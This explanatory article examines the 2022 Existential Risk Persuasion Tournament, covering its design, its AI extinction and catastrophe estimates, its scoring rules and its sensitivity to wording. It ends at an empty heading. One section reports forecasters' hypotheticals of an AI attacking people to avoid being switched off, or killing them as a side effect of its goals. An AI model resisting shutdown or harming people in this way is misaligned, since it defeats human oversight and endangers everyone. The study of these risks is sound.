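# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates of AI-caused extinction and catastrophe by 2100

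## How the tournament produced its estimates

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by then, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. These figures come from a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. All four numbers are opinions about a distant date, so their reliability depends a good deal on whom the institute asked, exactly what it asked them, and what incentives it gave them.

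### Organisers and participants

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at the institute, recounts the tournament's origins in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the summer of 2021, he and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier work had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to run a large tournament on threats to humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, a book with a table of his personal probabilities for such threats, and many people were quoting it. Many people were also claiming, after the fact, to have seen COVID-19 coming. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey in which a large group had answered the same questions about several of these threats, and found none. They found mostly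 individual authors' guesses, along with a survey that people at one conference had filled in quickly. In this literature, "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, in another post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post and the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverse these numbers, which must be a mistake, since Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

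The superforecasters had earned the name in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Experts were harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements after a group discussion, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the notice that accompanied the 2023 working paper. The experts included specialists in the four fields and 15 general existential-risk experts, who study threats to humanity as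 a whole. The institute chose the number of specialists in each field roughly in proportion to the number of questions it planned to ask on that subject, so AI had the most, about 30, while Karger remembers about ten for nuclear weapons. An expert who answered a question outside their own specialty counted as a "non-domain expert" for that question.

The experts who took part were those willing to spend months on a forecasting project. Karger calls them a convenience sample and does not present them as representative of their fields.

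### The two AI questions

According to Karger, the organisers spent about six months on definitions, some of them three pages long. The institute asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by each of three dates: 2030, 2050 and 2100. It also asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by the same three dates.

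With a world population of about 8 billion in 2022, the catastrophe threshold meant about 800 million deaths, and the extinction threshold meant that fewer than one person in 1.6 million survived. An AI-designed pathogen that killed 5% of humanity, or 400 million people, would be among the worst disasters in history but would count under neither question. A disaster that left a million survivors would count as a catastrophe but not as an extinction. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and let most people live, that would also count under neither question, although it might well fit Ord's term "existential catastrophe", which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A slow decline in which AI killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years would not count either.

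The extinction threshold shaped the answers. One team pointed out that the world's uncontacted peoples alone probably number about ten thousand, twice the threshold, and several teams doubted that an AI system would have any reason to hunt down people in remote places. A participant who agreed could expect humans to lose control of their future and still give a very low probability of extinction. Readers of Hadshar's post asked why the institute had not included a direct question about loss of control. Someone involved in the institute's work, who had not been there when the organisers set the questions, guessed that deaths were easier to define.

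The two percentages also overlap. Almost any course of events that brought the population below 5,000 by 2100 would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, so the 2.13% includes the 0.38%, and adding them would count extinction twice.

### From private forecast to final forecast

Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could choose to answer more.

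The tournament had four stages. Participants first entered their own forecasts and written reasons, before they could see anyone else's. The institute then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, with the expert teams drawing from all the fields, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage it merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

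Teams also wrote a joint account of their reasoning, which Williams calls a team wiki. It gave the best argument for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures that members found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. To encourage good arguments, the institute paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. The discussion took place in writing on an online platform and ran to more than five million words. No moderator steered it towards the sources of disagreement. Karger, who followed it as an administrator, found some exchanges excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand.

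Participants in the tournament mostly failed to persuade each other. The private first-stage medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, and the final medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio only fell from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger is reluctant to credit the debate even with this narrowing, because AI safety was in the news at the time and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing views when the prospect of being proved wrong is remote. The final medians are therefore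 much closer to each group's initial views than to a joint conclusion.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

For questions that resolve by 2030, the institute could reward accuracy in the ordinary way. It held grant money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is a well-known example. A forecaster who answers *q* pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. Someone who believes that the true probability is *p* therefore expects to pay

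*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*q* − *p*)² depends on the answer, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so moving the answer up or down from there can only cost money.

None of this helps with questions about 2050 or 2100. As Karger says, a promise of ten dollars for being right about 2100 motivates nobody, and many participants will not live to collect it. Low probabilities are also hard to tell apart by scoring a single outcome. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecaster who said 0.38% will get a Brier score of about 0.00001 and one who said 3% will get 0.0009, which is barely different on a scale where the worst score is 1. If AI has caused extinction, hardly anyone will be left to score the forecasts. By contrast, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's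 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Participants gave their own forecast, then predicted the superforecasters' answers and, separately, those of the experts in the field. The predictions closest to each group's actual answers earned the best scores.

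In an invented example, five superforecasters put the probability of some event by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 8%, so their median is 0.5%. Two experts, Ana and Ben, cannot see these answers. Ana believes the probability is 4%, but she expects superforecasters to be more sceptical and predicts that they will say 0.6%. Ben believes it is 0.5% and predicts that they will say 2%. Ana wins because her prediction is closer to the superforecasters' median. Ben's own belief matches that median exactly, but it does not count towards his score. The organisers can score the predictions within days because the result does not depend on whether the event happens.

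*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that predicting other people's opinions can lead forecasters towards the truth, depending on who those people are. The basic version of the method splits highly accurate forecasters at random into separate teams and has each team predict the other's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly do best to study it carefully too, since that is how they can find out what the other team will conclude. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice on which people converge without communicating because each expects the others to make it.

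But forecasters could also score well without being accurate, for example if they all wrote 10% because each expected the others to. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 proposal that the method works only under ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. The choice of target also matters. Karger says in the interview that people asked to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex subject might simply say 50%.

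In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. As Karger later described it, 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. A third simply said what they thought, a third were paid for accuracy against the real outcome, and a third were paid for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. Both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, and they did about equally well. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it cannot establish that the method improves forecasts about 2100, because the experiment needed questions with known answers.

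The tournament did not reward the forecasts behind its headline numbers. Hadshar lists "incentivized" forecasts, with reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, among the XPT's advantages over ordinary expert surveys. Karger is more exact in the interview, explaining that no payment was attached to people's own beliefs about the long-run risks, which are what the institute mainly reports. In the invented case, Ana's 4% and Ben's 0.5% would enter the expert median, while their predictions of 0.6% and 2% would only decide who got the bonus. The scheme may have improved the published figures indirectly by making participants think about why others disagreed, but nobody stood to lose money by entering a careless or exaggerated figure of their own for 2100. The scores can also be used to pick out forecasters who may deserve more weight, a question for the later evidence.

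### Medians, and who counts as a domain expert

The institute summarises each group by its median, which is less sensitive than the mean to a few very high answers. The five invented superforecasters have a median of 0.5% but a mean of almost 2%, because one person said 8%. Had that person said 40%, the mean would have risen above 8% and the median would not have moved. When estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, the mean mostly reflects the few highest answers. Medians are also less affected by careless entries, which the XPT did contain. One participant recalled a forecaster who put the number of humans yet to live at under 100. However, a median does not show the spread of answers, which was very wide in this tournament.

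The institute uses "domain experts" to mean the AI experts when it reports estimates of AI risk, and experts from all fields when it reports estimates of the total risk to humanity from all causes. Of the AI experts, 30 answered on AI catastrophe and 29 on AI extinction. The tournament asked about total risk separately rather than adding up the answers on individual threats. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

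The tournament's estimates of extinction by AI were 3% and 0.38%, but people often quote them as 6% and 1%. Karger does so in the 2024 interview, after giving the correct figures. The mistake is easy to make because 6% was also the AI experts' estimate of AI extinction in the private first stage, before they had discussed it with anyone.

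## The AI estimates by group and date, and beside other risks

The median AI expert gave a higher probability than the median superforecaster for both outcomes and all three dates. The final medians in the table come from Hadshar. Each ratio is the AI experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
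| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

Hadshar gives AI medians only for these two groups. Readers can compute the medians for the general existential-risk experts and the non-domain experts from *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public release of the tournament's data and code. It includes the anonymised forecasts and each expert's specialty.

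The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed college graduates during the tournament. Their median estimates for AI extinction were 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and the last two were close to the AI experts' medians. Little can be concluded from this, because the median answer fell about a millionfold when the institute asked the public about human extinction in odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. Replying to readers of the institute's announcement, an employee guessed that the wording affected tournament participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

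### How the gap changes with the date

The two groups' estimates of AI-caused extinction differ 200-fold for 2030 and 8-fold for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. The ratio shrinks while the gap grows largely because of when each group expects the danger.

The forecasts are cumulative, so subtracting each date's estimate from the next gives a rough idea of the timing. Of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by AI, 0.35 percentage points, or 92%, fall after 2050. For the AI experts, it is 1.9 points out of 3, or 63%, so they expected a larger share of the risk to come early. The superforecasters' risk per year is almost five times as high in the second half of the century as between 2030 and 2050, while the AI experts' is about 30% lower.

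The ratio of 200 is fragile because it depends on a very small number, the superforecasters' median of one chance in a million for 2030. If that median had been one in 100,000, the ratio would have been 20, although most people would have read both figures as meaning that the event will not happen. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, since most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The ratio for 2100 is more informative because the estimates are larger.

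### Catastrophe first, then extinction

Since nearly any path to extinction passes through a catastrophe, the extinction forecast splits into two parts:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe).

For 2100, dividing the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate gives a second factor of 0.38 / 2.13 = 0.18 for superforecasters and 3 / 12 = 0.25 for AI experts. The experts' catastrophe estimate is 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters', and their second factor is 1.4 times as high, so the gap in extinction estimates is 5.6 × 1.4, or about 8-fold. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 12% for catastrophe and kept their own 0.18, their extinction estimate would have been 2.1%, not far from the experts' 3%. With their own 2.13% and the experts' 0.25, it would have been only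 0.53%.

For 2050, the two factors contribute more equally to the gap. The superforecasters' second factor is 0.04 and the AI experts' is 0.22, so the 37-fold gap combines a 6.8-fold difference in the first factor with a 5.4-fold difference in the second. A possible reason for the difference in the second factor is that superforecasters expected any AI disaster before 2050 to involve fairly limited systems, which might kill hundreds of millions of people but could not kill everyone, while AI experts thought much more capable systems might exist by then.

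This arithmetic uses group medians, and a ratio of medians is not the same as the median of individual ratios. For example, three invented forecasters might put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, a ratio of 0.1, but the forecasters' own ratios are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, with a median of 0.05. The real second factors could be off by as much or more, and checking them would require computing each participant's ratio from the individual forecasts. A modest difference such as 0.18 against 0.25 could easily disappear or reverse. The 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe does not have this problem, because it comes from the answers to a single question.

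### Would anything kill all but 5,000 people?

Many teams thought extinction very unlikely because an AI system would have to kill some 8 billion people spread over the whole planet, including two million in the Sahara. Nuclear strikes or a pathogen might empty the cities, but the remaining groups would be harder and harder to reach. One team argued that humanity could survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single tribe were completely isolated. That may be true, but a surviving tribe of a few hundred people would still count as extinction under the tournament's definition.

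The teams that saw no reason for an AI to hunt down remote groups argued that an AI attacking people to avoid being switched off would need to deal only with those able to switch it off. One team compared villagers in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which nobody expects an AI to exterminate. Another asked why an AI seeking resources would confine itself to Earth when space has far more material. An AI would also need time to take over chip supplies, mines and robot factories, and meanwhile several nuclear powers, with forces on every continent and under the sea, would be trying to stop it.

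Participants with higher estimates replied that an AI would not have to hunt anyone down, because people might die as a side effect of what it did. Hadshar lists several ways they thought this could happen. An AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or use up the resources people need to live. One team imagined a system that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding. Others pointed out that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once.

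I think the side-effect reply is better because it does not depend on the AI finding people. Living on a remote island protects a family from a war on the mainland but not from a loss of oxygen. However, an AI that can change the atmosphere is far more powerful than one that can start a war, so only people who already expect such systems this century will find the reply convincing. Disagreement over whether to expect them is largely what divides the groups over catastrophe too.

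In discussing catastrophe, the teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether people would give it power. Those with low estimates said that current methods might need further breakthroughs, that AI enthusiasts had a poor forecasting record, and that nobody would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. Those with high estimates answered that recent progress had exceeded predictions and that companies and armed forces would hand over control to gain efficiency or speed. These arguments probably matter more to the gap between the 0.38% and 3% extinction estimates than the arguments about remote islands. It is hard to be sure because some participants wrote much more than others, and the arguments they wrote down may not be the ones that changed their forecasts.

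### AI beside nuclear war, disease and natural disasters

The superforecasters did not regard AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Their medians for the tournament's other risks are below. "Non-anthropogenic" events are those that humans do not cause, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, except for natural pathogens, which had their own question.

| Superforecaster medians | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
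|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Non-anthropogenic events | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

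The estimated risk of catastrophe is higher from nuclear war than from AI at every date, but the ratio falls from 50 for 2030 to less than two for 2100. The estimated risk of extinction from nuclear war is ten times that from AI for 2030, but AI's is higher for 2050 and 2100. Hadshar describes AI's as roughly an order of magnitude higher for those two dates, but the medians in the same post are three times as high for 2050 and five times as high for 2100.

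The ranking changes because superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing the 2100 median for extinction by the median for catastrophe, as before, gives 18% for AI and about 2% for nuclear war. Participants expected a war between great powers to mainly affect the Northern Hemisphere and spare places like the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. Several teams also cited remote places as a reason to doubt AI extinction, but forecasters evidently gave this less weight, perhaps because an AI, unlike a spent nuclear arsenal, could keep pursuing survivors.

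The order also differs from Ord's. In *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war, which makes engineered pathogens 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause one. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's broader definition and later date explain some of the difference in the size of the estimates, but they can hardly explain such a large reversal.

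The two pathogen rows are less comparable with the rest. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute kept these questions out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them would produce dangerous ideas. Participants answered them in surveys at the beginning and end, without giving reasons. Even so, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys.

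### The specialists on their own subjects

Specialists in nuclear and biological risk also mostly gave higher figures than the superforecasters. The nuclear medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the biological ones come from Williams. The last column divides the extinction median by the catastrophe median, and the same reservation about ratios of medians applies.

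| Risk by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction / catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| | Nuclear experts (13) | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| | Biological-risk experts (7) | 3% | 1% | 33% |
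| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| | Biological-risk experts (7) | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear weapons at 0.55%. Some sources give their estimate as 3%, but that does not match the institute's table for that question. The 3% is probably their estimate for extinction by AI, mislabeled.

Specialists and superforecasters differ on nuclear extinction by a factor of 7.4, close to the factor of 8 for AI. On AI they disagree mainly about whether hundreds of millions of people will die at all, whereas on nuclear weapons they disagree more about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Their estimates of nuclear catastrophe differ only twofold, and the remaining factor of 3.7 comes from the step between catastrophe and extinction. The institute suggests that this reflects different views of nuclear winter, the cooling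 that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out sunlight. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The pattern is similar for engineered pathogens, with a 100-fold gap on extinction and less than a fourfold gap on catastrophe, although with only seven experts the median is one person's answer.

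Experts from outside a field did not always give lower estimates than the field's own experts. The general existential-risk experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.7%, slightly above the nuclear experts' estimate, while the non-domain experts put it at 0.19% and the college graduates at 2%.

### Why the separate risks do not add up to the total

The superforecasters' medians for the five separate risks add up to about 8% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 9.05% for any cause. For extinction, they add up to 0.47%, less than half the group's 1% estimate for any cause.

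The median forecast for total risk can exceed the sum of the medians for individual risks even if every forecaster's arithmetic is correct. If three forecasters each give 3% to a different one of three risks and zero to the other two, the median for each risk is zero, and so is the sum of those medians, but every forecaster's total is 3%. The total also covers causes that had no question of their own, including ones that nobody has thought of.

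Overlap between risks has the opposite effect. If an AI system designed a pathogen that killed a billion people, the deaths could count under both AI and engineered pathogens, but only once in the total. How much the risks overlap depends on how one pictures the future. In the 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some respondents found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

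For the same reasons, these figures give only a rough idea of AI's share of the total. Dividing 0.38% by 1% suggests that AI accounts for about 38% of the extinction risk estimated by superforecasters. The same calculation for experts, 3% divided by 6%, is less reliable because the two figures come from different sets of experts.

### How participants would divide money and researchers

The institute asked participants about priorities as well as probabilities, both at the start and in the follow-up survey. Hadshar reports three questions, which asked how participants would divide different resources among the risks: an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers who could work on anything, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

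Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that superforecasters in the follow-up survey gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they would give AI their next $10,000. One possible reason is that the first two questions concern additional resources, whose value depends on how much others already spend. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The $50 billion question sets existing spending aside, and AI's percentage share was lowest on that question for both groups. Superforecasters may also have given extra weight to extinction, for which they ranked AI first, or believed that money could achieve more in AI than in nuclear policy. The answers cannot separate these explanations,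 but they do show that a superforecaster could put the probability of AI-caused extinction well below 1% and still want more people working to prevent it.

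## How widely individual answers were spread

The Forecasting Research Institute's public data contain 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Seven are exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Among the other 156, the 5th percentile is about 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the 95th percentile is 37%, about 390,000 times as high.

### Zeros, outliers and annual rates

Analysts sometimes restate these forecasts as annual risks. If the risk *p* is the same every year, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − *p* and all 78 years from 2023 to 2100 with probability (1 − *p*)^78. The total risk is therefore

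1 − (1 − *p*)^78.

At the 95th percentile, *p* is 0.593% a year, and the formula gives 37%. Multiplying 0.593% by 78 would give 46%, which is too high because humanity can go extinct only once. The two methods agree for tiny risks such as the 5th percentile, 0.00000121% a year, which comes to about 0.0001% either way. The highest answer in the data, 3.19% a year, comes to 92%. The constant rate is a simplification, since both groups expected the risk to change over the century.

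No evidence could change the mind of someone who really assigns a probability of zero, so most of the seven forecasters who answered zero probably meant "too small to bother with". Zero also has no logarithm, and answers that differ by factors of millions are hard to plot or compare without logarithms. The percentiles above leave the zeros out, which makes a group look more united than it was. A chart can instead show them at a stand-in value such as one in a quadrillion, which keeps those forecasters visible but puts them at an arbitrary distance from everyone else.

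Even excluding answers of zero, the superforecasters' highest answer for 2100 is about 100 billion times their lowest. Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers far below the rest, and the others range fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. The 15 general existential-risk experts agreed most, with answers for 2100 that differ by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Disagreement in this sense was larger for nearer dates. The pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the AI experts' answers for 2030 ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Much of that range may matter little, since one in a billion and one in a million both effectively mean "no" for 2030. Karger says in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that the ratio between two estimates matters when they are multiplied by a cost, while the gap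 in percentage points matters when the goal is to get the total risk below, say, 5%.

Participants also disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war. For extinction by nuclear weapons, the 95th percentile answer is about 5,700 times the 5th, compared with 390,000 times for AI. However, more people answered zero on the nuclear question (10 out of 161).

Estimates ranged this widely partly because nothing limits how far off an estimate of a small probability can be. titotal contrasts this with guessing the population of Tanzania, which most people know is between ten thousand and a billion, so even a bad guess can miss by only about five orders of magnitude. Forecasters who break the problem into steps can also end up far apart without disagreeing much about any one step. If extinction requires six things to happen in turn, giving each an 80% chance results in 26%, giving each 50% results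 in 1.6%, and giving each 20% results in 0.006%.

### What different averages do with these answers

When answers differ this much, the choice of average has a large effect on the result. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The median is 0.4%. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by five, is about 6.7%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product, is about 0.13%. The table shows how these averages change when one of the five changes their answer.

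| Invented answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Lowest answer a thousand times lower | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.03% |
| Highest answer 90% instead of 30% | 0.4% | 18.7% | 0.16% |

The median is the right figure for what a typical member of the group believes. The arithmetic mean suits an official who considers all five members equally likely to be right and wants to know how many deaths to expect, but six of its 6.7 percentage points come from one person. The geometric mean gives equal weight to everyone's order of magnitude, which makes sense if people are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. But one extremely sceptical answer can lower it a lot, and a single zero makes it zero.

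Excluding zeros, the mean estimate of the annual risk of AI extinction in the tournament data is 0.12%, the median is 0.013% and the geometric mean is 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean, so the choice of average matters a lot to anyone who wants a single number, but individual answers differed by much more.

### Why the confidence intervals look narrow

Although individual forecasts differed widely, the Forecasting Research Institute's 95% confidence intervals for the medians are fairly narrow. For total extinction risk by 2100, a reader of the institute's announcement noted that the upper end of the interval is about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for domain and non-domain experts, and five times for general existential-risk experts.

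A confidence interval for a median depends on the number of people and on the answers near the middle. If the 88 superforecasters were a random sample from a larger population of similar people, each would have an even chance of answering below that population's median. The number who did would behave like the number of heads in 88 coin tosses, with an average of 44 and a standard deviation of √88/2, or about 4.7. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard deviations each way, from about the 35th lowest answer to the 54th. The 34 lowest and 34 highest answers could be far more extreme without changing it. Forecasters also like round numbers, so answers probably cluster in the middle, which would narrow the interval further.

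With 15 people, the same method uses the range from the 4th answer to the 12th, which covers more than half the group. The general existential-risk experts could therefore have the widest interval even though their answers on AI were the closest together. The interval estimates where the median would fall if the institute had drawn another similar sample. It can be narrow even if superforecasters' answers differ by a factor of 100 billion or their median is wrong.

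### Pessimism about everything, and careless answers

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, and suggests this might be tested by asking people how close the Cold War came to a nuclear catastrophe. The risks themselves may also be linked, since someone who expects rapid progress in AI might expect it to make biological weapons or nuclear war more likely. He sees no way to distinguish these explanations from simple optimism and pessimism.

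The same pattern could arise if some people write "one in a million" for the kind of event that others call 1%. The estimates for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts are evidence against this as an explanation of the gap between the groups. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from such disasters, about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply give higher figures for every rare event. However, forecasters could base those estimates on a long historical record, which does not exist for AI.

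Some of the spread comes from poor answers. Participants recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One participant, who had apparently been counted as a superforecaster but denied being one, remembered a teammate who said that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Someone who believes that might sincerely give extinction a probability of zero.

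Others describe ordinary fatigue. In replies to the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then forgetting the subject while waiting more than a week for feedback. The same person thought most teammates' notes were hastily written and never got to know the dozen or so people on the team, who were mostly anonymous. Karger accepts that effort varied and would ask fewer questions next time. But he argues that the same complaint applies to any survey of experts, and that these participants put in more work than those in earlier studies of the same risks. Medians limit the effect of a few absurd answers, but not of many tired people picking plausible-sounding numbers.

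### How much the wording matters

The roughly millionfold drop in the public's answers is more worrying. The institute recruited 912 college graduates for that survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and first asked them for percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. The institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time showing them about ten examples of known probabilities and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The 1 in 30 million figure is only for AI, though some accounts give it for all causes.

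The first answer for all causes was 750,000 times the second, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Because the institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, the result does not show how much each contributed. People generally perceive a probability as less risky when it is written as a percentage than as a frequency, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A respondent who wants to express slight concern might therefore be content with 1% but find "1 in 100" alarming and choose a larger X. The examples probably also acted as anchors, numbers that pull people's guesses towards them. When the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger is unsure whether these people were bad at judging small probabilities or just meant that the risk was as low as possible.

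Percentages can also anchor people's answers, because the ones used in daily life nearly always lie between 1 and 100. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Modesty can have a similar effect. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. His answer is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

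Giving people examples can also improve their guesses. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can use known death rates to test which way of asking works best, but it is much harder to establish whether the best method for bee stings is also the best for extinction.

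The institute had not repeated the wording experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Its employee's view that they would be less affected than the public is reasonable, but, as a reader replied, the effect could still be large. If a change of wording lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only a hundred, their estimate would become 0.03%. Wording can affect AI specialists' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked specialists about future events in two ways, either for the year by which an event would reach a given probability or for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the specialists' answers to them were inconsistent.

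The tournament's briefing on AI risk may have anchored participants' answers. Of the seven earlier estimates it listed, four were 5%, and the others were one in ten, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' private median was 6%, close to the most common estimate on the list. The listed estimates may not have been independent of each other, because, as titotal argues, one prominent thinker's 5% can become the moderate position that everyone else adopts. Anchoring can also lower estimates. A participant who gave 22% suspected that others had taken Ord's 10% as the most alarmed opinion they could respectably hold. The superforecasters had the same briefing and ended at 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answers on its own.

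### Whether to put a number on extinction at all

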